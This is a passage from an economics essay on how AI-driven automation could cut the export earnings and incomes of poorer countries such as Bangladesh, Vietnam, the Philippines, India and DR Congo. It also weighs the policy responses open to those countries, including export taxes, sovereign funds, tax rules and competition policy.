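Debt is more dangerous because a debtor has to keep exporting to pay its creditors. If foreign-currency payments take exports worth 4% of GDP and export prices fall by 40%, the same payments take exports worth 6.7%. Each further price fall raises the burden. Because the country receives nothing in return for these exports, its income after debt payments can fall below what it would have in autarky without debt.

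**Unemployment.** The limit assumes that people who lose export jobs start producing what the country used to import. *Trade and Development in a Fracturing World* (Khandelwal, 2025), a review of trade research on poorer countries, cites an estimate that changing industries costs a Brazilian worker 1.4 to 2.7 years' wages. A study of 56 countries put the cost at 3.7 years' wages in developing countries and 2.6 in developed ones. Many workers who lose formal jobs move into informal work, where they avoid unemployment but produce less.

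Suppose an export industry employs 10% of a country's workers and half of them never find other work. If wages are 60% of income, output falls by about another 3%. Wage floors, as in Levy Yeyati's model, make such losses more likely.

**Capital.** A country in autarky would be poorer than the formula implies if investors had already moved their money abroad. If capital earns 35% of income and 30% of the capital stock leaves, output and wages both fall by about 12%. Interest earned abroad offsets part of this loss, but most workers do not receive it.

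High returns would speed up this process. Trammell considers an investor who has equal amounts of capital in two countries and puts all new investment into one of them. That country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade with a 5% return, but after only a year with a 100% return.

The formula compares two economies with the same technology, so it leaves out what firms learn by selling to demanding customers abroad. If losing its export industries lowered a country's growth from 5% to 4% a year, its income after 25 years would be 21% lower than if it had kept them. Economists have no agreed estimate of this effect. Khandelwal cites Goldberg and Ruta, who argue that research has neglected the effects of trade on long-run growth.

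If larger industries are more productive, a country can lose by opening to trade when foreign competition shrinks the industries where scale matters most, leaving it poorer than it would be without trade. The economist Frank Graham used this argument to defend tariffs. In two versions of Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare's model with economies of scale, Russia would be 2.1% and 7.1% richer without trade, though they warn that the results depend heavily on the assumed strength of the scale effects.

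### Would cheap machines make up for lost exports?

AI could also raise a country's income without trade by increasing what it can produce for itself. If trade is worth 16% of income and AI makes the home economy 20% more productive, the country would be about 1% richer than it is now even if it lost all its trade. If trade is worth 27%, home productivity would have to rise by 37% for the country to break even. The gains Cerutti and colleagues predict for low-income countries are far smaller, but they did not assume that machines do nearly all work.

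Optimists think gains that large are possible because poor countries would not have to invent or train AI themselves. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026, the economist Alex Imas described a world where openly available models stay six to nine months behind the best ones, so every country soon has them. Imas also noted that mobile banking is much more common in Nigeria than in Germany and suggested poor countries might skip stages of development in the same way. The Argument's column adds that AI could make good teaching, health care and infrastructure planning much cheaper. An AI tutor or doctor that costs almost nothing to run requires little foreign currency, so a country could keep these benefits even if its exports collapsed.

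Machine-made goods could also get cheaper. Suppose a country's exports fall from 30% of GDP to 5%, mostly minerals and tourism. If everything it imports becomes 90% cheaper, the 5% buys two thirds more than the 30% did. But if fuel and food were half of its imports and their prices do not fall, buying the same amounts takes 15% of GDP. The country can then afford only a third of its usual fuel and food, with nothing left for machinery. Near-free imports therefore help only if they include essentials such as fuel and food.

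Trammell made the related argument on the podcast that if machines become productive enough to do most work, interest rates will rise and machine-made goods will become cheap, so small savings will soon buy a lot. A country that owns foreign shares worth 20% of its GDP would earn 1% of GDP a year at a 5% return and 6% at a 30% return. The higher income could replace a large part of what the country had gained from trade.

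High returns would hurt debtors, however. Keller put Sub-Saharan Africa's net foreign debt at 43% of GDP. If all of it carried interest, a rise in the rate from 5% to 15% would increase annual interest payments from about 2% of GDP to 6.5%. Trammell accepts that poor countries are in a worse position than the American public because they start with so little wealth and own so little of the global economy.

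How much of the gains from AI reaches poor countries also depends on what AI suppliers charge. Imas compared electricity, whose benefits went mostly to the people and firms that used it, with social media, where the platforms kept much of the profit. Poor countries can share in the gains as customers if AI turns out like electricity, but if it turns out like social media, they may pay high prices to companies they don't own.

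### Catch-up growth after AI

Pessimists argue mainly that poor countries would lose the industries through which others became rich. According to The Argument's column, textiles were the first step in almost every successful industrialization since Britain's. Poor countries can sell clothing because their labor is cheap, and if robots are cheaper, producers that use them would take the whole market. Rich countries would also have less reason to admit foreign workers, which would reduce another source of foreign currency.

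That leaves natural resources and tourism. The column warns that mines and oil wells that run without workers could make politics more violent, because whoever controls the government could collect the revenue without needing the rest of the population. Such a country's national income could hold steady while most of its people became poorer.

Coefficient Giving estimates the cost of adopting AI late using a model in which machines take over a growing share of tasks in rich countries over 15 years, until the economy grows by 18% a year. Poor countries follow the same path ten years later because they have low wages, high interest rates, and less of the electricity, data and skilled management that automation needs. The post links this delay to a simple rule. If machines are ten times less attractive relative to workers in a poor country, and their cost halves every three years, automation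 becomes profitable there about ten years later.

After 25 years, average income in low- and middle-income countries other than China is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. Ten years of growth at 18% multiplies income by 5.2, which accounts for most of the gap. Each year of faster adoption is worth $42.6 trillion in present value, more than a third of the world's annual output.

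These figures do not show poor countries getting poorer, since incomes rise on both paths from the same starting average of $4,200 a person. The post predicts that AI will eventually benefit everyone enormously. Its model has no trade, so it cannot show whether falling export prices would make a country poorer in the meantime. Separately, the post argues that demand will grow for minerals, energy and tourism, but that automation will not make Ethiopian clothing factories more competitive.

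Some critics find the scenario too extreme. The post cites a survey in which AI experts expected growth of about 5% a year in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, and an IMF scenario in which high AI adoption adds only about 4% to Sub-Saharan Africa's GDP over ten years. Coefficient Giving replies that these forecasts do not assume full automation. It concedes that its argument matters much less if robots cannot do most physical work, because poor countries could then specialize in exports that need manual labor.

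Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the post, thinks a fixed delay is too optimistic. Many countries have still not fully adopted electricity, so they may never complete the same path. The few countries that caught up used low wages to enter export industries and reinvested the earnings in equipment. If machines take over low-wage work, a country without savings has no obvious way to buy its first machines.

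One reader of The Argument's column answered a similar worry by suggesting that communities could pool their money to buy a few cheap robots and use the income to buy more. This could produce rapid growth from a small start, but only if the robots earned money from local customers or from exports that foreign robots do not already make more cheaply. Local sales also would not bring in the foreign currency needed to pay for imported robots.

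Whether poor countries catch up therefore depends largely on whether growth, once machines do most work, comes mainly from ideas, such as better designs and software, or from owning more machines. Poor countries can copy ideas cheaply but have to pay for each machine. Coefficient Giving thinks they can catch up only if growth comes mainly from ideas, and expects the gains during the transition to come through expensive machines. Optimists such as Imas put more weight on AI models that anyone can download. Both views could be right for different parts of the economy, with teaching and medicine improving quickly everywhere while factories, farms and power supplies in poor countries lag for decades.

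## Which exporting economies are most exposed, and what they could do

A fall in export prices hurts a country in proportion to the share of exports in its GDP. A country with a large share of the world market could cause such a fall by expanding its own exports, as in Bhagwati's case. Progress abroad is more dangerous when buyers can easily switch to another country or to a machine. Exposure also depends on how much of its imports a country could make for itself, and on who owns the machines that do the work, because the owners receive much of the savings from automation.

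The next table applies these questions to five economies. The export shares are World Bank figures for 2024 from Factshot's *How trade-dependent is the economy?* The shares of world markets use World Trade Organization totals from Prothom Alo's *Bangladesh retains second spot in global apparel exports*.

| | Bangladesh | Vietnam | Philippines | India | DR Congo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exports in question | Clothing | Electronics | Call centers, office work | Software, office work | Cobalt, copper |
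| All exports, share of GDP | 10.5% | 90.2% | 25.8% | 21.2% | 48.8% |
| Real income lost if all export prices fall 10% | 1.1% | 9.0% | 2.6% | 2.1% | 4.9% |
| Share of world market | 6.9% of clothing | About 2% of all goods | 0.5% of all services, far more of call center work | 2.7% of all services | Most of the world's cobalt |
| Can buyers switch? | Easily, to other exporters | Foreign owners can move factories | Easily, to AI or other countries | Easily for routine work | Slowly, by redesigning products |
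| Home output of imported goods | Most of its rice, little fuel or cotton | Most food, few advanced parts | Some food, little oil | Most food, many manufactures, little oil | Some food, little machinery |
| Can machines do the work? | Cutting yes, sewing much less | Much of the assembly | Much of it | Much of it | Already do much of the mining |
| Who owns the machines? | Mostly local factories | Mostly foreign companies | Foreign AI suppliers | Foreign AI suppliers | Mostly foreign mining companies |
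| Main danger | Growth abroad | Growth abroad, and some drag from its own growth | Growth abroad | Neither for the whole country, growth abroad for software | Its own growth, and progress abroad that saves resources |

### Clothing and electronics

Bangladesh is a common example of a country that automation could ruin. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025) cites experts who think the country could lose as much as 60% of its garment jobs in 15 years. But exports are only about a tenth of its GDP, so even a 10% fall in all its export prices would cost it about 1% of its real income. Losing the industry would be much worse, because clothing pays for most of the country's imports. Knitted clothing alone made up 46.8% of export revenue in 2025, according to World's Top Exports' *Bangladesh's Top 10 Exports*.

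Clothing prices are already falling, but exporters blame factors other than automation. Between January and September 2026, the EU paid 6.54% less per kilogram for Bangladeshi clothing and bought 5.74% less of it, according to *Bangladesh suffers steepest export decline among EU's major garment suppliers* (2026). Because Bangladesh sold less, its own expansion cannot explain the lower price. Exporters blame weak European demand and US tariffs, which have pushed Chinese clothing towards Europe. One industry leader also mentions orders moving to India, but India's sales to the EU fell by 10.69%.

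A similar squeeze occurred in 2025, when the EU imported 13.78% more clothing at prices 10.27% lower, according to *Bangladesh apparel prices drop nearly 4% in EU amid weak demand* (Hossain, 2026). The tariffs helped Bangladesh in the US, where its share of clothing imports rose to 10.53% in 2025 while China's fell from 20.83% to 13.66%, according to The Daily Star's *Bangladesh's share in US apparel market rises to 10.53%*. If all of Bangladesh's export prices had fallen by 6.54% relative to its import prices, its real income would be about 0.7% lower. The actual loss is probably smaller, since a stronger euro or a switch to simpler garments would also lower the price per kilogram in euros.

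Vietnam is much more exposed. Its goods exports reached nearly $473 billion in 2025, according to Việt Nam News' *VN ranks 18th among world's top exporters in 2025*, or about 92% of the $514 billion GDP given in Vietnam Briefing's *Economic Indicators, FDI, and Trade Trends*. Acemoglu and Ventura estimate that, on average, each extra point of growth lowers a country's terms of trade by about 0.7%. With exports at 90% of GDP, Vietnam would lose 0.63 points of each extra point of growth this way and keep a little over a third, so growth would still make it richer. The economy grew by 8% in 2025, so its terms of trade would have had to fall by nearly 9% that year to cancel the gain.

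Even this estimate probably overstates the drag, because much of the value of a phone assembled in Vietnam comes from imported parts, which also become cheaper. VCCI News' *Vietnam Trade 2025* reports that Vietnam's trade surplus fell from 4.12% of total trade in 2023 to 2.3% in 2025. A former head of the country's statistics office takes this as a sign that trade is adding less to GDP. The surplus can also shrink for better reasons, such as factories importing more machinery.

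AI is currently good for Vietnam's exports. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, says that demand from AI supported high-tech trade in 2025 and names Vietnam among the strong exporters. In the longer term, the danger is that robots could replace assembly workers. Foreign-invested companies handled about $663 billion of Vietnam's $930 billion in goods trade in 2025, and they could install the robots in Vietnam or in their home countries. If they chose Vietnam, exports and GDP could stay high while wages fell and the profits went abroad.

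### Office work and remittances

The Philippine outsourcing industry earns over 8% of the country's GDP. If AI cut the price of all this work by 25% and workers produced no more than before, real income would fall by about 2%. If each worker also did 15% more work, as the customer support agents studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues did, and clients bought all the extra work, the loss would be about 1.1%.

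Filipinos working abroad send home about $40 billion a year, roughly as much as outsourcing earns, according to Under Development, a newsletter on economic development. This income does not depend on the price of Philippine exports, and much of it could come from work that AI is slow to replace, such as nursing and elder care. If AI makes rich countries richer while such work still needs people, migrants' wages may rise. Remittances would have to rise by about 25% to make up for a loss of 2% of GDP.

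The newsletter Under Development considers migration the most promising option for many poorer countries. Poorer countries received about $654 billion in remittances in 2024, more than they received in foreign investment or aid. Recorded remittances fell by only 1.6% during the pandemic, while foreign investment in poorer countries other than China fell by more than 30%. The newsletter also cites Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett, who found that the same worker earns about four times as much in the US as in the median country they studied.

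The Philippines has sent workers abroad through a government program since 1974, but no industrial boom has followed. Families spend most of the money sent home on consumption and housing. Large remittances also raise the value of the currency, which makes the country's other exports more expensive. Receiving countries can also stop admitting workers. Britain opened a visa route to care workers in 2022, recruited more than 220,000 people, and closed the route to new applicants abroad in mid-2025, although the sector still had over 100,000 vacancies. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI in rich countries may also start competing for care work.

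India faces the same competition from AI in software, but it has more kinds of exports and a much larger home market. The price cuts analysts expect this year come to about 0.2% of GDP, while the economy is growing by more than 7%. The risk is greater for young graduates. India's top IT firms hired about 600,000 of them in the 2022 financial year and about 120,000 in 2025, according to an earlier post by Under Development. Part of the drop reflects the end of a pandemic hiring boom.

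### Raw materials and resource-saving AI

Of the five economies, the Democratic Republic of the Congo is the most likely to grow in a way that lowers its export price enough to cancel the gain, because it dominates the world's cobalt supply. Suppose a country has 70% of a market, and the elasticities of world demand and rivals' supply are both 0.5. Burger's formula gives a demand elasticity for its exports of (0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) / 0.7, or about 0.93. If the country sells 1% more, the price falls by slightly more than 1% and its revenue drops.

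Progress abroad could also reduce the need for raw materials. Korinek and Stiglitz model this in the same way as labor-saving innovation, except that rich countries now combine natural resources, *N*, with skilled labor, *L*:

$$Y = L^{\gamma} N^{1-\gamma}$$

An innovation raises *γ*, which means that skilled workers take over tasks that used to consume resources. For example, software might plan truck routes that burn less fuel. Firms adopt the innovation if *L*/*N* is above 1. The price of resources then falls if

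$$\frac{L}{N} < e^{1/(1-\gamma)}$$

Natural resources earn about 5% of world income, so the right side is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, and in this model resource-saving innovation practically always lowers the price of resources. For example, if *L*/*N* is 2 and the innovation cuts the resource share from 5% to 4%, world output rises by 0.7% but the price of resources falls by 19%, because resource owners' share of income falls by a fifth. A country that exports resources worth half its GDP would lose nearly a tenth of its real income.

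This prediction may be wrong for Congo. Computers and power grids need cobalt and copper, so AI may raise demand for Congo's exports even as it reduces demand for oil. Korinek and Stiglitz themselves expect exporters of oil and of rare earth metals to fare very differently. Higher prices would raise Congo's national income, but its people might see little of the money. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) warns that mineral revenue lets elites stay in power through patronage, and notes that Congo remains among the poorest countries despite its cobalt.

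### Is export-led industrialization ending?

Korinek and Stiglitz argued in 2021 that poor countries could no longer develop by exporting labor-intensive manufactured goods alone. AI Frontiers, Rethink Priorities and Under Development have since made similar arguments. Their usual example of the old path is South Korea, which moved from wigs, plywood and clothing to ships, cars and semiconductors. Each industry earned foreign currency and built skills that the next one needed.

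There is good evidence that firms learn by exporting. Under Development describes an experiment in which researchers gave foreign orders to randomly chosen rug workshops in Egypt. Those workshops reported profits 16% to 26% higher than the others and eventually made better rugs with the same looms.

Part of the case for pessimism has little to do with AI. In Britain, Sweden and Italy, manufacturing jobs began to decline when income reached about $35,000 a person in today's money, according to Under Development. In India and much of sub-Saharan Africa, the decline began at about $1,800. Bangladesh's garment exports tripled between 2010 and 2024 while employment in the industry stayed flat. AI could make it harder still to enter the industry. AI Frontiers reports that competitive garment factories are starting to need AI-powered cutting machines, which cost far more than a row of sewing machines.

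Trade data support a more optimistic view. The International Cotton Advisory Committee (ICAC 2026) finds that Bangladesh, Vietnam, Cambodia and Pakistan have gained ground in clothing as China's dominance has weakened. Vietnam's goods exports grew by more than 16% in 2025. The World Bank's *Trade Watch* (2026) reports that trade in services also kept growing that year, led by services delivered online. These figures show that poor countries can still expand their exports, but not that the exports will employ many people, which is what most pessimists worry about.

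People in poor countries may keep their jobs as long as they cost less than machines, but software could become cheaper than they are much sooner than robots do. In Coefficient Giving's example, robots take about 14 years to become as cheap as workers in Malawi. Under Development estimates that the cost of running AI at a given level of ability falls by a factor of 10 to 50 each year. Even at the slower rate, the cost of software would fall from $150 a day to $3 in less than two years.

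Low wages may therefore protect garment workers for a decade or more, but they offer little protection in routine office work. Office workers are protected for now because AI still makes mistakes and some regulators require human checks. Kenya's plan to attract a million outsourcing jobs in five years is therefore riskier than a plan to expand clothing exports. Korinek and Stiglitz also suggested call centers as a new source of exports, but warned that services a company can outsource may be easier to automate.

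### What governments can do at home

**Export taxes and limits** can offset a loss from a country's own growth, but only if the country, or a group of countries acting together, has a large share of the market. Congo suspended cobalt exports in February 2025 to stop a slide in prices, and replaced the ban with quotas that October. Indonesia's 2020 ban on raw nickel exports was instead meant to force companies to build smelters there. Its exports of processed nickel have since grown severalfold, but *Under Development* notes that the smelters are Chinese-owned and have harmed the environment.

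Clothing exporters could not easily copy these policies. Bangladesh, Vietnam, India, Cambodia, Pakistan and Indonesia together sold about 21% of the world's clothing in 2024, compared with China's 30%. If the elasticities of world demand and rivals' supply are both 1, the best joint export tax for the six is about 12%. Each member would gain by quietly selling more, and Chinese factories would take some customers. If automated sewing becomes practical, a higher price would also encourage buyers to switch to it sooner.

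Moving workers into other industries helps against both kinds of loss. *Under Development* looks for exports that earn foreign currency, employ many people and let workers become more productive over time, but finds none that do all three.

- Farming employs many people, but as it becomes more productive it needs fewer of them. Kenya's cut-flower industry, a success, earns over $800 million a year and employs well over 100,000 people.
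- Tourism earned Africa $42.6 billion in 2024, about a seventh of what India's technology industry earns.
- Labeling data for AI companies has proved unreliable. On some projects, Filipino workers' pay fell from $10 a task to less than a cent after the work became available in cheaper countries.
- A large data center employs only 100 to 200 people.

Besides finding new exports, a country can diversify by making more of what it now imports, which makes a loss less likely under Bhagwati's criterion. Namibia has struggled to find European buyers for hydrogen made with solar power, but a country that imports diesel could use solar power at home instead and save foreign currency.

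**Domestic adoption of AI.** Adopting AI at home mainly protects against harm from growth abroad, because exporters that use AI can match rivals' lower costs. Levy Yeyati's model suggests that governments should favor adoption in export industries, where extra sales can pay for the imported AI. Korinek and Stiglitz would also steer firms towards technologies that employ more people, and would have governments adapt AI tools for small farmers, much as American farm advisers spread new methods starting in the late nineteenth century.

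Earlier digital tools have had mixed results. Rethink Priorities found in earlier work that weather forecasts sent by text message raised crop yields in sub-Saharan Africa by up to 66%. Mobile money in East Africa reduced poverty and helped families through bad times, but the evidence that it made whole economies more productive is much weaker.

**Buying shares in AI companies.** A country that owned part of the AI industry would earn more when AI reduced the value of its exports. This would offset a loss from growth abroad, and the country would not need to know which exports will suffer. But the investment would have to be large. To replace a loss of 2% of GDP at a 5% return, a country would need shares worth 40% of its GDP. The return would be higher if AI companies did better than investors now expect, but share prices already include the success they do expect.

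Korinek and Stiglitz propose that companies which receive government aid, or build on publicly funded research, should give shares to a national fund. This suits the US better than Bangladesh, which has few such companies. Mineral exporters have a more practical source of money. Alaska saves part of its oil revenue in a fund that pays its residents a yearly dividend, and Congo could in principle do the same with cobalt. African countries have instead set up a $60 billion fund to build AI capabilities at home, according to AI Frontiers. That could speed up adoption, but it is a poor hedge, because African AI companies may fail if American ones succeed.

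### International rules

Korinek and Stiglitz argue that poor countries cannot solve the problem alone, since much of the gain goes to companies based elsewhere. One of their proposals is to tax multinational companies by splitting each company's worldwide profit among countries according to a formula. Companies can now shift profit to low-tax countries by choosing the prices their subsidiaries charge each other. A formula based only on sales would favor rich countries, where customers spend more.

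They also favor a minimum tax on multinationals. More than 130 countries agreed on a 15% minimum in 2021, but in 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American companies from parts of it. Such a tax would recover little of a poor country's losses. If local firms pay foreign AI suppliers 1% of GDP and 40% of that is profit, a 15% tax on the profit raises 0.06% of GDP.

Competition policy could save more by lowering the price of AI itself. In the same example, a 20% price cut would save 0.2% of GDP. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that poorer countries set up a joint competition authority, because a single small country cannot control a company worth more than its GDP. They cite the European Union's investigations of Google, which no single member could have carried out effectively. The authority would have to regulate the total price, because in Athey and Scott Morton's model a supplier that faces a cap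 on one fee raises another.

Korinek and Stiglitz would let poor countries use inventions for free before the patents expire in rich countries. Inventors would lose little, since they earn most of their money in rich countries. Drug companies already sell some medicines to the poorest countries at steep discounts. International rules also allow governments to license essential drugs without the patent owner's consent, though Korinek and Stiglitz say that threats from rich countries often stop them. Looser patents would help less with AI, because companies can keep their programs secret.

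Taxes, competition rules and patents affect what a country pays for AI, but they don't raise the price of its exports. Rich countries would have to change what they automate to reduce a loss from growth abroad at its source. Korinek and Stiglitz note that low interest rates and tax breaks for equipment have made automation there artificially cheap. They also cite Lant Pritchett's argument that rich countries raise pay for unskilled work by keeping out foreign workers, which gives companies a reason to invent machines to do that work. Admitting more migrants would weaken that incentive and add to remittances, but governments can quickly reverse such policies, as Britain did with its care visas.
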